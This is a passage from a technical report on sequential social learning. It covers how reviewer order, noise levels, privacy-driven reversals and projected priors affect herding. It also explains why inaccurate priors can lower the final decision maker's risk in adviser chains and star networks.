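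Ottaviani and Sørensen find that letting the juniors speak first is optimal only in special circumstances. If a senior expert speaks first, the juniors do not dare to disagree. If several juniors speak first and agree, even the senior may be unable to report a contrary signal credibly. With five or more experts of nearly equal but distinct reputation, no speaking order brings out all the relevant information. A committee with abler members may herd more and decide worse, as happens when the first reviewer in the 70% line improves slightly. *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, a thesis on the two-expert case, finds that having the senior speak first generally works better than having the junior speak first, and that letting the experts choose when to speak works better than either.

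These results do not provide a simple rule to replace the Sanhedrin's, and it is sometimes better for the experts to report at the same time.

### Which noise levels still allow learning

For binary signals, whether asymptotic learning holds depends on the cascade range. If nobody's signal is perfect, it holds exactly when, for every accuracy level below 100%, reviewers more accurate than that level keep arriving. Otherwise the public belief can go beyond everyone's range on the wrong side. For example, a line with a 90% accurate expert in every hundredth place would still settle on the wrong verdict at least 1.2% of the time, by the bound for identical agents, which depends only on the strongest signal.

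A much weaker condition suffices for Gaussian signals. It is enough that reviewers with noise levels below some fixed ceiling keep arriving, however rarely and however noisy the others are. Their verdicts prevent the public odds from settling at any finite value, and the overturning principle holds for a dissenter of any noise level, so the proof for identical agents still works.

Learning can fail if noise levels grow without limit. At public log odds x, agent n, with noise level σ_n², dissents with probability of roughly exp(−σ_n²x²/2). If σ_n² grows in proportion to log n, this probability is a power of 1/n. Once x is large enough, the sum of these probabilities over all later agents is finite, and with positive probability nobody ever corrects a wrong herd. If σ_n² grows more slowly than log n, the sum is infinite at every x and the agents end up right.

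Reviewers who could see one another's signals would learn the truth despite far more noise. They would learn it whenever the sum of 1/σ_n² is infinite, which holds even if σ_n² = n.

### Reports blurred for privacy

Noise can also enter after the decision. Liu and Rahimian (2025), in *Privacy-Aware Sequential Learning*, consider employees who report in turn whether a new AI tool is useful, and who worry about what their answers reveal about their own work. The reporting system protects them by sometimes reversing a recommendation before anyone sees it. The chance of a reversal is

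½ exp(−ε_n d)

where d is the distance between the employee's signal and the threshold between recommending and not recommending. A smaller ε_n means more reversals and more privacy. Each employee gets a level that suits them, and the others know only how these levels are distributed.

With Gaussian signals of equal quality, the public belief still converges to the truth when decisions are disturbed and, surprisingly, does so much faster in the long run than when they are undisturbed. If the signal is H plus noise of variance σ² and ε_n is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2, the log odds of the true state after n reports approach (n/(2σ⁶))^(1/4). For σ = 1, this is about 27 after a million reports, compared with 5.3 for undisturbed decisions. After only ten reports, the formulas give 1.5 for disturbed decisions and 2.1 for undisturbed ones, although neither formula is reliable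 for such small numbers.

The reversals help because they depend on the signal. Undisturbed recommendations reveal very little once nearly everyone believes the tool is useful, but reversals still occur. They are more common if the tool is useless, because signals then tend to lie closer to the threshold. Employees with small ε_n matter most, because their reversal rate falls most slowly as the threshold moves away. Unequal privacy therefore leads to faster learning in the long run than any fixed level of privacy, provided some employees have ε_n close to zero. For any distribution of levels between 0 and a fixed ceiling, with no one at exactly zero, the log odds grow at least like log n and at most like √n.

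The error rate of the published reports goes to zero, which is what Liu and Rahimian mean by asymptotic learning, but so slowly that infinitely many reports are wrong. The employees' own recommendations, before any reversal, are wrong only finitely many times, because the log odds grow like n^(1/4) and this makes the chance of a contrary signal fall fast enough.

None of this makes learning complete when signals are binary, because those signals are still bounded. If each signal is correct 70% of the time, long-run accuracy falls from 84.5% to 70% as the average chance of reversal rises from zero to about 24%. Just past that point, accuracy jumps to 78%, because the reports have become so weak that a cascade needs a lead of three instead of two.

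## Agents with different priors who assume that others are like themselves

Reviewers may know exactly how well each colleague reads a manuscript and still disagree about how many manuscripts are sound in the first place. Before any verdicts come in, agent n's threshold in the basic Gaussian model is

λ_n(q_n) = 1/2 + σ_n² log( c10 q_n / (c01 (1 − q_n)) )

The prior odds and the cost ratio appear here only as a product, so a wrong prior shifts the threshold just as a different cost ratio would. A reviewer with noise level 1 who thinks that 70% of manuscripts are unsound and minds both errors equally has a threshold of 1.35. A colleague with the same noise level who thinks that half are unsound, but minds accepting a bad manuscript 7/3 times as much as rejecting a good one, has the same threshold. Earlier verdicts only multiply the product by another factor, so an editor can never use the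 two reviewers' verdicts to tell them apart.

The editor may still want to know whether a reviewer has a different prior or different tastes. If half of all manuscripts are unsound, the first reviewer's prior is wrong, and data on past manuscripts could correct it. The second reviewer has made no mistake and may just disagree with the editor about what matters. Because of the equivalence, results about agents with different tastes also apply to agents with different priors, as long as everyone would make the same choice once they knew the state.

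### What reviewers know about one another's priors

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone else's assumed prior. Reviewers can then work out one another's thresholds, so they agree on how much evidence each verdict carries despite their different priors. With noise level 1 and equal costs, a skeptic with q = 0.7 accepts 36% of sound manuscripts and 9% of unsound ones. An acceptance from this reviewer multiplies the odds of soundness by 4.1, while a rejection divides them by only 1.4. For an optimist with q = 0.3, an acceptance multiplies the odds by 1.4 and a rejection divides them by 4.1. The skeptic's odds and the optimist's odds always differ by the same factor, but their shared evidence keeps growing, and with unbounded signals both become nearly certain of the truth.

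Reviewers may instead know only how priors are distributed, for example that half of their colleagues start from 0.3 and half from 0.7. They then average over the two thresholds, and an acceptance multiplies the odds of soundness by about 1.8. The factor would be 2.2 if they knew that the reviewer started from an even prior. A dissent is also weaker evidence, because it might come from someone with an unusual prior. After a long run of acceptances, a rejection always brings a neutral observer's odds for soundness down to 7 to 3 or lower, but it may not bring them down to even.

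The public belief still converges to the truth in this case, because observers calculate the probability of each verdict correctly and every reviewer, whatever their prior, is more likely to accept a sound manuscript than an unsound one. This last condition would fail if reviewers had opposed aims. Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, point out that if some agents want to match the state and others want to mismatch it, each decision can become equally common in both states, at which point learning stops.

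The third possibility is projection, in which agents interpret earlier agents as if those agents shared their own assumed prior and noise level. Psychologists have long studied a similar tendency, the false-consensus effect. Gagnon-Bartsch (2016), in *Taste Projection in Models of Social Learning*, describes an early study in which, on 32 of 34 yes-or-no questions, people who gave an answer thought it was more common than people who gave the opposite answer did. This need not be a mistake, since one's own answer is some evidence about other people's. But in later work that Gagnon-Bartsch cites, people gave their own answer nearly twice the weight of an anonymous stranger's. In *Heterogeneous Tastes and Social (Mis)Learning*, Gagnon-Bartsch reports experiments in which people learned from one another's choices. The results are consistent with the same pattern, and information about others'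 tastes did not remove it. These studies concern tastes and opinions, so they make projection of priors plausible but do not measure it.

Projection is harmless when everyone really is alike, even if they all share a wrong prior. Suppose every reviewer assumes that 90% of manuscripts are unsound, when the true figure is 50%. They are right about one another, so they read the verdicts correctly. They treat any given manuscript as they would if 90% really were unsound. In that case, reviewers with unbounded signals would learn the truth with probability one about both sound and unsound manuscripts, so the actual proportions make no difference. In log odds, the wrong prior adds a constant of 2.2 in favor of unsoundness, while the evidence from verdicts grows without limit. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues accordingly assume an even prior only to simplify the presentation.

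The early reviewers still do badly. With noise level 1 and equal costs, the first reviewer accepts only 4.5% of sound manuscripts. If the signals were binary and right 70% of the time, no signal could overcome the prior, so every reviewer would reject every manuscript.

### How a projecting agent updates

The projection models of Rhim and Goyal and Seo and colleagues assume that agents know how good their own signals are. The second agent sees the first decision, h_1, and updates its odds of state 0 to

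b/(1 − b) = q_2/(1 − q_2) × P(h_1 | H = 0)/P(h_1 | H = 1)

This is Bayes' rule, and the error lies in the two probabilities. The first agent really decided with threshold λ_1(q_1) and noise level σ_1². The second agent puts its own threshold λ_2(q_2) and noise level σ_2² in their place, and so takes the probability of a rejection to be

P(reject | H) = Φ( (λ_2(q_2) − H)/σ_2 )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

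For example, suppose an optimist with q = 0.3 accepts a manuscript and a skeptic with q = 0.7 decides next, both with noise level 1 and equal costs. Optimists accept easily, so the acceptance favors soundness by a likelihood ratio of only 1.4 to 1. The skeptic would have accepted only on a strong signal and assumes the optimist had one, so the skeptic uses a ratio of 4.1 to 1. The skeptic's belief that the manuscript is unsound therefore falls from 70% to 36%, when it should fall only to 62%.

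The third agent updates in two steps. It first treats h_1 exactly as the second agent did, but with q_3 and σ_3² in the formulas, and arrives at a belief b. It then assumes that the second agent had also arrived at b before looking at its own signal, and so used the threshold λ_3(b). The third agent multiplies its odds by the ratio of the probabilities of h_2 at that threshold. Later agents continue in the same way. Agent n starts from b = q_n and, for each earlier decision in turn, replaces

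b/(1 − b) with b/(1 − b) × Φ(λ_n(b)/σ_n) / Φ((λ_n(b) − 1)/σ_n) after a rejection,

b/(1 − b) with b/(1 − b) × [1 − Φ(λ_n(b)/σ_n)] / [1 − Φ((λ_n(b) − 1)/σ_n)] after an acceptance.

The priors of earlier agents appear nowhere in this calculation.

The following figures give the third reviewer's belief that the manuscript is unsound, for noise level 1 and equal costs.

| Earlier verdicts | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 |
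|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Reject, reject | 74% | 77% | 81% |
| Accept, reject | 62% | 64% | 65% |
| Reject, accept | 35% | 36% | 38% |
| Accept, accept | 19% | 23% | 26% |

Two verdicts remove most of the gap between the optimist's and the skeptic's beliefs. Seo and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian noise, the beliefs of agents who differ only in their priors stay in the same order after any shared history. A bound in their proof also implies that every verdict narrows the gap in log odds. Here, the gap falls from 1.69 to 0.38 after two acceptances, and to 0.14 after an acceptance and a rejection. If the optimist and the skeptic had known the earlier reviewers' priors, it would have stayed at 1.69. Projection narrows the gap because each reviewer finds a verdict more convincing the less they expected it.

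Agents with unequal noise levels make a different mistake because each assumes that everyone else's verdicts are as reliable as its own. A first rejection by a newcomer with noise level 1 and an even prior has a likelihood ratio of 2.2 to 1, but a specialist with noise level 0.25 treats it as 5.3 to 1. Specialists therefore defer too much to newcomers, who make the opposite error and defer too little to specialists.

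### Why the latest verdict weighs most

In the table, the latest verdict alone determines whether the third reviewer's belief is above or below 50%. The second verdict draws on more evidence than the first, because the second reviewer had seen the first verdict as well as their own signal. The third reviewer also attributes their own prior to the second, so the overturning principle applies. With equal costs, a projecting agent therefore always leans towards the latest decision before looking at its own signal.

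The latest verdict affects beliefs far more when it breaks a run. The sixth agent from the basic model, for example, sees four rejections followed by an acceptance. With an even prior, noise level 1 and equal costs, the four rejections raise the agent's belief that the manuscript is unsound to 83%. A fifth rejection would have raised it only to 85%, but the acceptance lowers it to 39%. The acceptance favors soundness by about 7.5 to 1, which outweighs the four rejections combined.

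A reviewer who assumes that others share their prior will infer that a lone acceptance among rejections came from a strong positive signal. This inference is sound only if the dissenter does share that prior. The dissenter may instead be an optimist who needed no strong signal to accept, an explanation the reviewer never considers.

### What projection costs a short line

Projection can make a reviewer more or less accurate, depending on whether the reviewer's own prior was right. In the earlier example, a skeptic with q = 0.7 follows an optimist with q = 0.3. The figures below are the skeptic's error rates for two values of the true prior, with noise level 1 and equal costs.

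| What the skeptic does with the optimist's verdict | p0 = 0.5 | p0 = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Interprets it using the optimist's real prior | 32.0% | 23.4% |
| Interprets it by projection | 27.4% | 30.4% |

When half of all manuscripts are unsound, the skeptic's prior is too pessimistic. Overrating the optimist's acceptances partly corrects for this, so the skeptic does better by projecting than by interpreting the verdict correctly. When the skeptic's prior is right, there is no error to offset, and the skeptic would do better to ignore the optimist. Rhim and Goyal, and Seo and colleagues, also consider the separate question of whether someone could choose priors to exploit such compensating errors.

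### Passing on estimates instead of verdicts

Agents can avoid projection if they pass on numerical estimates instead of verdicts. Da Col, Rojas and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *On Word-of-Mouth and Private-Prior Sequential Social Learning*, study a line of agents tracking a quantity that drifts over time. In each round, only the first agent measures the quantity directly. Each later agent receives a noisy copy of its predecessor's estimate and combines it with its own prediction from earlier rounds. Agents know how accurate each agent is but don't know one another's predictions, hence the name "private-prior".

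That knowledge is enough to remove the effect of the priors. An agent's estimate is a weighted average, with weight α on the new measurement and 1 − α on the agent's prediction. Before passing the estimate on, the agent subtracts the prediction's contribution. The next agent divides what is left by α and recovers the measurement, along with the noise added in transmission. Dividing by α magnifies this noise, so noise with variance s adds s/α² to the variance of the next agent's measurement, or 4s when α is one half.

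The noise therefore builds up along the line. In a simulation with three agents, where each link adds noise of variance 1, the long-run noise variances in the agents' measurements are 1, 3.7 and 10.6. The mean squared errors of their estimates were 0.66, 1.58 and 2.73.

Da Col and colleagues compare this with a word-of-mouth arrangement, in which the last agent's estimate becomes everyone's starting point for the next round. The three agents' errors were then 0.78, 1.49 and 2.10, so the first agent did worse and the other two did better. The first agent starts from a poorer prediction, so it puts more weight on its measurement, and more of that measurement reaches the others.

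Reviewers who pass on verdicts can't subtract a prior in this way. A reviewer who knows an earlier reviewer's prior can reinterpret the verdict, but can't work out what it would have been without that prior. But each reviewer adds a fresh signal, while the private-prior line has only one measurement per round. Da Col and colleagues note that in a long enough line, hardly any of that measurement's information reaches the end.

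### Why wrong herds still break up

Rhim and Goyal write that with unbounded signals "incorrect herding does not occur", and Seo and colleagues write that herding happens "with arbitrarily low probability". Both reason that an agent can always receive a signal strong enough to outweigh the earlier decisions. Correct herds form whenever agents learn, so Seo and colleagues' claim can only be about incorrect herds.

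The stated reason is not enough to establish the claim, because a wrong herd can last forever even when dissent is possible at every step. This can happen when noise levels grow in proportion to log n. The usual proof doesn't apply either, because it requires the odds of the false state to be a martingale. A projecting agent's odds are not a martingale, since the agent updates them with the wrong probabilities. Mistakes about other agents also can't be assumed harmless. In *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026), agents see samples of earlier decisions, and even an arbitrarily small misunderstanding of how the sampling works can destroy learning.

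The claim does hold under some conditions, and the argument given here is this report's own. The argument assumes that noise is Gaussian, the two errors are equally bad, and there are finitely many types of agent, each with its own noise level and a prior strictly between 0 and 1. The order of the types is fixed in advance, and for some number M, each type appears at least once in every M consecutive agents. It covers the case of a sound manuscript, and the argument for an unsound one is symmetric.

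Each agent assumes that all the others are of its own type, so after any history it acts as it would in a line made up only of that type. In such a line the assumption is correct, so learning occurs with probability one.

Now suppose that reviewers have started to reject the manuscript. Let p_k be the chance that an agent of a given type would accept it after k more rejections in a row. In a line of that type alone, the run of rejections would last forever with probability

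(1 − p_0)(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…

Since that line learns, this product must be zero, which requires the sum p_0 + p_1 + p_2 + … to be infinite. In the mixed line, agents of this type act on only some of the turns. Each rejection makes the next acceptance less likely, so the p_k keep falling, and the sum is still infinite over any selection that includes at least one in every M of them. Every wrong run therefore ends with probability one.

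It ends with an acceptance, and every type assumes that the agent who accepted was like itself. By the overturning principle, every type now assigns the truth a probability of at least one half.

From there, a correct herd has a fixed minimum chance of starting. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues prove this for a line of one type. Starting from even odds or better, their method gives a chance of at least

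2Φ(1/(2σ)) − 1

that nobody in the line ever decides wrongly again. This is 38% for noise level 1 and 68% for noise level 0.25. In the mixed line, the chance that nobody errs is a product with one factor for each agent, and each factor also appears in the product for a line of that agent's type. Leaving factors out of a product of probabilities can only raise it. The chance for the mixed line is therefore at least the product of the minimum chances for the separate types. With one type at each of these two noise levels, that is 0.38 × 0.68, or about 26%.

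So whenever a wrong run ends, there is at least a 26% chance that it was the last. With probability one, the wrong runs eventually stop, and only finitely many agents decide wrongly. Agents therefore learn despite projection, and because the argument works separately for sound and unsound manuscripts, they do so for any true prior.

If all noise levels are equal, the priors only have to stay within fixed limits. They need not come from a finite list or recur. Suppose all priors lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Agents keep the same order of willingness to accept after any shared history, so a reviewer with q = 0.9 would always be the least willing. Even a line of only such reviewers ends up accepting a sound manuscript, and the actual reviewers are at least as willing at every step. With noise level 1, each acceptance that ends a wrong run then has at least a 38% chance of starting a correct herd,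 whatever the mix of priors.

The same comparison shows that learning remains inefficient. A reviewer with q = 0.1 would be the most willing to accept, but even in a line of only such reviewers, the opening run of wrong rejections has infinite expected length. The opening run in the mixed line is at least as long on average, so its expected length is also infinite.

### Where the argument would fail

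The argument assumes equal costs only for convenience. It also holds for unequal costs, because a projecting agent with unequal costs acts exactly like one with equal costs and a different prior.

The argument requires that a line of agents of a single type would learn the true state. Without unbounded signals, even such a line can settle on the wrong verdict. Agents must also be right about their own signals, and those signals must be independent given the state. If a reviewer misjudged its own noise level, or if one flaw in a manuscript misled every reader in the same way, the line might not learn. The argument also doesn't cover *condescension*, as *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023) defines it, because condescending agents underrate everyone else's signals while reading their own correctly.

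Limits on the types matter because each agent in line could otherwise be more stubborn than the last. Suppose reviewer n starts from log odds of n in favor of unsoundness. After an unbroken run of rejections, the chance that reviewer n accepts a sound manuscript falls so fast that the sum of these chances over all reviewers is finite, and a wrong herd can last forever. Having finitely many types prevents this and also keeps the product of the minimum chances above zero. The order is fixed in advance so that reviewers can't choose when to speak based on their signals, which would create a further problem.

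The argument also requires the agents to want the same thing, so that a correct decision moves every type towards the truth. Gagnon-Bartsch's investors have unbounded signals too, but some want the safer of two assets and others the riskier one, and each group overestimates how many investors share its taste. When a risk-seeking investor correctly buys the riskier asset, a cautious investor takes the purchase as a sign that the asset is safe, because she overestimates how many investors are cautious. As a result, the investors never all learn which asset is safer.

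Finally, projection has to be complete. An agent who thinks that most colleagues share its prior, but not all, no longer acts as if everyone in the line were of its own type. Bohren and Hauser prove that agents still learn when their models of one another are approximately right, but only if some decisions stay informative however extreme beliefs become. A few reviewers who ignored the record would satisfy this condition. In the Gaussian line nobody ignores the record, and each further verdict with the majority carries less information. Bohren and Hauser add that Frick, Iijima and Ishii found settings without this property in which small errors do prevent learning. Neither Bohren and Hauser's theorem nor the argument for complete projection covers a reviewer who assumes that nine colleagues in ten share its prior.

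## Why an inaccurate prior can help the last decision maker

An endless line of projecting reviewers can end up right, but most real panels have only a few members, and often only the last verdict counts. Rhim and Goyal showed that, with two reviewers, the last verdict can have a lower Bayes risk when both start from inaccurate priors than when both start from the true prior, provided the two priors are inaccurate in compatible ways. This is surprising because reviewers who start from the true prior each judge as well as they can alone, and projection does no harm.

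The shortest chain has two members: an adviser, who reads the manuscript and gives a verdict, and a decider, who sees that verdict, reads the manuscript and makes the final decision. Seo, Raman and Varshney give the example of a person who decides with help from an AI system in *Probability Reweighting in Social Learning*. Each agent minimizes its own expected loss, judged by its own beliefs, without trying to help the other. The decider also projects its own prior onto the adviser.

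### When advice changes the decision

The decider accepts if its own signal is above a threshold, which is higher after the adviser rejects than after the adviser accepts. The advice therefore changes the decision only when the signal falls between the two thresholds. Let D0 be the probability of this for an unsound manuscript and D1 the probability for a sound one. Because the decider projects, neither probability depends on the adviser's prior.

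Now suppose the adviser raises its own threshold λ_1 slightly, so that a few borderline acceptances become rejections. If the manuscript is unsound, each such change prevents a wrong final acceptance with probability D0. If it is sound, each change causes a wrong final rejection with probability D1. The threshold that serves the decider best is the one where these effects balance:

c10 p0 f_0(λ_1) D0 = c01 (1 − p0) f_1(λ_1) D1

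Here f_0 and f_1 are the probability densities of the adviser's signal in the two states. An adviser who starts from q_1 sets its threshold where f_1/f_0 equals c10 q_1/(c01 (1 − q_1)). Putting the two together gives the best prior for the adviser:

q_1/(1 − q_1) = p0/(1 − p0) × D0/D1

Seo and colleagues prove this condition for any continuous signals where a higher value is stronger evidence for state 1. By Bayes' rule, the right-hand side is the odds that a manuscript is unsound, given that the advice will change the outcome. An adviser who wants to be useful should start from the share of unsound manuscripts among those where the advice will change the outcome, rather than the share among all manuscripts, which suits an adviser who only wants to be right.

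With Gaussian signals of equal quality, these shares are equal only when p0 = c01/(c10 + c01), apart from the trivial cases where the state is certain in advance. With equal costs, that means p0 = 50%.

### A case with 30% unsound manuscripts

Suppose that p0 = 0.3, both noise levels are 1 and the two errors are equally bad. If the decider starts from the true prior, its threshold is −0.71 after an acceptance and 1.06 after a rejection. About 62% of its signals for unsound manuscripts and 48% for sound ones fall between these values. Unsound manuscripts therefore make up about 35% of the cases where the advice changes the decision, so the best prior for the adviser is 0.35 instead of 0.3.

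When the decider's prior can also be adjusted, Seo and colleagues find that the risk is lowest if the adviser's prior is 0.38 and the decider's is 0.23. The adviser's threshold then rises from about −0.35 to 0.01, so the adviser rejects 50% of unsound manuscripts instead of 36%, but also 16% of sound ones instead of 9%.

| Adviser's prior | Adviser's own error rate | Decider's error rate, starting from 0.30 | Decider's error rate, starting from 0.23 |
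|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 25.3% | 22.14% | 22.28% |
| 0.38 | 26.2% | 21.99% | 21.86% |

The decider's lower prior helps only if the adviser's prior has changed too. With an accurate adviser, it makes the decider slightly worse.

The gain is very small. The Bayes risk falls from 0.2214 to 0.2186, so over 10,000 manuscripts the decider makes about 28 fewer mistakes, while the adviser makes about 86 more. Having an adviser helps far more, since the decider alone would err 25.3% of the time. Reducing both noise levels by about 3.5% would help as much as the best pair of inaccurate priors.

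### Open-minded and closed-minded priors

Rhim and Goyal call an adviser open-minded if its prior overstates the probability of an unlikely state, so that the prior is above p0 when p0 is small and below p0 when p0 is large. Seo and colleagues call the opposite tendency closed-minded. When noise levels are equal, the best adviser is open-minded and the best decider is closed-minded. In a chain of three agents, the first two should be open-minded and the last closed-minded.

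These names fit best when the two errors are equally bad. If rejecting a sound manuscript is three times as bad as accepting an unsound one, the adviser's best prior lies between p0 and 75% instead of between p0 and 50%. So when 60% of manuscripts are unsound, the best adviser starts from a prior above 60%, even though a manuscript is already more likely to be unsound than sound.

Open-mindedness helps because an adviser with a strong prior gives the same verdict on almost everything. In the example, an adviser who starts from the true prior accepts 83% of manuscripts, and one who starts from 0.38 accepts 74%. The verdict's mutual information with the state, which measures how much the verdict reduces uncertainty on average, rises from 0.074 bits with the first adviser to 0.087 with the second. It would peak at 0.092 bits if the adviser's threshold were about 0.4. Rhim and Goyal point out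 that open-mindedness increases mutual information without maximizing it. The decider has no use for information that leaves its decision unchanged, and it cares about the balance between the two types of error as well as the total number.

Part of Rhim and Goyal's original proof relied on an inequality that they had checked numerically but not proved. Seo and colleagues later proved it for Gaussian noise, using a known property of the tails of the normal distribution.

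### When one agent has better information

The result also covers unequal noise levels. In the best pair, the adviser's prior is below p0 exactly when the decider's prior is above c01/(c10 + c01), which is 1/2 for equal costs. A decider whose prior favours unsoundness needs a strong signal before it accepts. The range of signals where advice can change its decision is then closer to the typical signal of a sound manuscript, so advice matters more often for sound manuscripts. The adviser should therefore put a higher prior on soundness than the true share of sound manuscripts.

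Seo and colleagues calculated the best priors for two adviser-decider pairs with unequal noise. When the adviser's noise level is 0.8 and the decider's is 1, the best priors follow much the same pattern as with equal noise, because the decider does not know that the adviser's information is better. The largest gain over accurate priors for any value of p0 is about 0.0039.

The pattern changes when the decider is the expert, with a noise level of 0.25 compared with the adviser's 1. The decider should now be open-minded, and for a wide range of true priors it should favor the less likely state. For p0 = 0.3, risk is lowest when the adviser starts from about 0.24 and the decider from about 0.74. The decider's error rate is then 13.4%, compared with 13.9% when both priors are accurate. The largest gain over all values of p0 is about 0.0060.

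Believing that most manuscripts are unsound, when 70% are sound, can help a projecting expert because it offsets the excessive weight the expert gives to the adviser's acceptances. With accurate priors, the adviser accepts 83% of manuscripts. After an acceptance, the expert's threshold falls to −0.01, although the adviser's real noise level justifies a fall only to 0.20. If the expert instead starts with a prior probability of 0.74 that a manuscript is unsound, the threshold after an acceptance is 0.17. This prior also makes the threshold much too high after a rejection, but an adviser whose prior is 0.24 rejects only 11% of manuscripts.

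Here, the inaccurate priors are a poor substitute for knowing the adviser's noise level. A decider who knew it would err 12.6% of the time with accurate priors. A decider who does not know it errs slightly less often by ignoring the adviser (13.88%) than by following the advice from an accurate prior (13.91%).

For the expert decider, the adviser's best prior crosses the true one several times as p0 varies. Seo and colleagues locate the crossings by solving

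e^x = [1 − βΦ(α − σ_1 x)] / [1 − βΦ(α + σ_1 x)]

where x is the logarithm of c10 p0/(c01 (1 − p0)), α = 1/(2σ_1), and β = 1 − Φ(−1/(2σ_2))/Φ(1/(2σ_2)). At each solution the adviser's best prior equals p0 and the decider's equals c01/(c10 + c01).

One solution is always x = 0, which is p0 = 50% for equal costs. There are at least two more if the right-hand side rises faster than e^x there, which means

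2βσ_1 φ(α) / (1 − βΦ(α)) > 1

where φ is the standard normal density. The left-hand side is 0.63 when both noise levels are 1, and 0.56 for the pair with levels 0.8 and 1. For the expert decider it is 1.30, and the crossings are at p0 of about 20%, 50% and 80%. Between 20% and 80%, apart from the midpoint, the best adviser is closed-minded. Outside that range, the best adviser is open-minded again. With an adviser at noise level 1, the condition holds once the decider's noise level is below about 0.42.

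### Many advisers and one center

Advisers often work in parallel instead of in a line. *Decision Making in Star Networks with Incorrect Beliefs* (Seo, Raman and Varshney, 2019) studies a center, such as a committee chair, that receives verdicts from several advisers, has its own signal, and makes the final decision. The advisers have equal noise levels and do not see one another's verdicts. The center projects, like the decider in the chain of two.

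The condition for each adviser's best prior is the same as before, except that D0 and D1 now average over what the other advisers might say. The center's best prior can be much further from p0. With two advisers, p0 = 0.3, equal costs and noise level 1 for everyone, the risk is lowest when the advisers start from 0.396 and the center from 0.737. The center therefore does best if it believes that most manuscripts are unsound when most are sound, which Seo and colleagues call a contrarian belief.

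| Advisers' prior | Center's prior | Center's Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.1976 |
| 0.300 | 0.737 | 0.2039 |
| 0.396 | 0.300 | 0.2015 |
| 0.396 | 0.737 | 0.1918 |

Changing only one of the priors to its best value raises the risk. The advisers' open-mindedness helps only if the center has the matching contrarian prior.

Projection makes unexpected verdicts more convincing, and with several independent verdicts this effect can outweigh the prior. After two acceptances, a center that started with a 30% chance of unsoundness lowers it to 17%, while one that started with 74% lowers it to 11%. This reversal cannot happen in a line of reviewers with Gaussian signals.

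The contrarian prior helps because it happens to correct the center's misreading of its advisers. The table below gives the thresholds the center would use with advisers who start from a prior of 0.396.

| Advisers' verdicts | Center projects from 0.300 | Center projects from 0.737 | Center knows all the priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rejections | 2.47 | 2.11 | 1.84 |
| One of each | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
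| Two acceptances | −1.07 | −1.58 | −1.47 |

The contrarian center comes closer to the correct threshold in every row. Its risk of 0.1918 is nearly as low as the 0.1914 of a center that knows the true prior and interprets the verdicts correctly.

As the number of advisers grows, the best priors for the advisers and the center all approach c01/(c10 + c01), whatever the true prior is. For Gaussian signals, Seo and colleagues prove that giving everyone this prior makes the center's risk fall exponentially at the fastest rate possible with two-valued verdicts, even for a team that coordinates its decision rules for the center's benefit. With noise level 1 and N advisers, the risk falls roughly like exp(−0.079N), so adding about nine advisers halves it.

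If everyone starts from a true prior of 0.3 instead, it takes about eleven more advisers to halve the risk. The relative advantage of the even prior therefore keeps growing with the number of advisers, although both risks become tiny. Verdicts are also much more useful here than in a line, because no adviser copies another. In the long run, about 1.6 independent verdicts are as useful as one signal that the center sees directly.

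However, mismatched priors can cause large errors when there are many advisers. Suppose the center starts from the true prior of 0.3 and the advisers from 0.5. The center expects 91% of advisers to accept a sound manuscript and 64% to accept an unsound one. In fact, 69% accept a sound manuscript, which the center takes as a sign that it is unsound. With enough advisers, the center rejects everything and is wrong about all the sound manuscripts, which are 70% of the total. The priors that work best with two advisers, 0.396 for the advisers and 0.737 for the center, also fail with many advisers, because the center then accepts everything and errs 30% of the time.

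In a line of reviewers, projection did not prevent learning, because each reviewer responds to the record so far. Independent advisers can't respond to earlier verdicts, so the center misreads every verdict in the same way, and more verdicts make it more confident in the wrong answer. Whatever prior the advisers share, the center's risk can still vanish, but only if the center has the right prior.

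### How much depends on projection

The result about the adviser does not depend on projection. Suppose the decider knows both the true prior and the adviser's prior, and interprets the verdict correctly. A slight change in the adviser's prior then changes the decider's thresholds. But these thresholds already minimize the risk, so small changes in them have almost no effect on it. The adviser's best prior must therefore still balance D0 and D1.

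In the example with p0 = 0.3 and noise level 1, an informed decider does best with an adviser who starts from about 0.42, even further from the truth than 0.38. The risk is then 0.2174, versus 0.2186 for the best pair under projection. Projection therefore makes the gain smaller, but it explains why the decider should have an inaccurate prior, since a decider who interprets the verdict correctly can do no better than start from the truth. The same applies to the contrarian center.

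Work on longer lines of agents without projection supports the case for open-minded advisers. *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism* (Smith, Sørensen and Tian, 2021) uses the standard herding model, where agents interpret one another correctly, to find which decisions are best for everyone when later agents' payoffs count for somewhat less. If the signals satisfy a log-concavity condition, each agent should lean against the choice that currently looks better. Herds should still form, but less readily when later agents' payoffs count for more. Rewarding agents whose successor makes the same choice is one way to achieve this.

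An earlier version, *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation* (Smith and Sørensen, 2005), treats herding as a special case of experimentation by a single person. Someone who faces the same choice many times may try the option that looks slightly worse because the result will improve later choices. An open-minded adviser does much the same, but someone else benefits.

Random mistakes can have a similar effect. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, Huang, Xia and Kong (2026) imagine experts who advise on whether to buy a stock that has a 75% chance of falling. A bad signal means the stock will certainly fall, and even after a good one it has only a 40% chance of rising. A perfectly rational expert therefore says "sell" on either signal. This advice is right 75% of the time, but asking more such experts adds no information.

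Now suppose the experts make random mistakes, more often when the two options are closer in value. One such expert recommends buying 27% of the time after a good signal and 0.7% of the time after a bad one. Alone, this expert is right only about 71% of the time. But a recommendation to buy almost certainly means the signal was good, and someone who combines several experts' advice perfectly is right about 75.5% of the time. The gain is again small. Huang and colleagues prove that for any group of two or more, there are signals for which imperfect experts do better than perfect ones. With three or more, a simple majority vote is enough to get this benefit.

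They also tested this with language models, whose temperature setting controls how random their answers are. On multiple-choice mathematics questions and a task of guessing which box a ball came from, majority votes over three or more answers did better at temperature 0.5 than at 0. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it may seem, because a model at temperature 0 gives almost the same answer each time it gets the same question. A vote then has little to combine, whatever causes the variety at higher temperatures.

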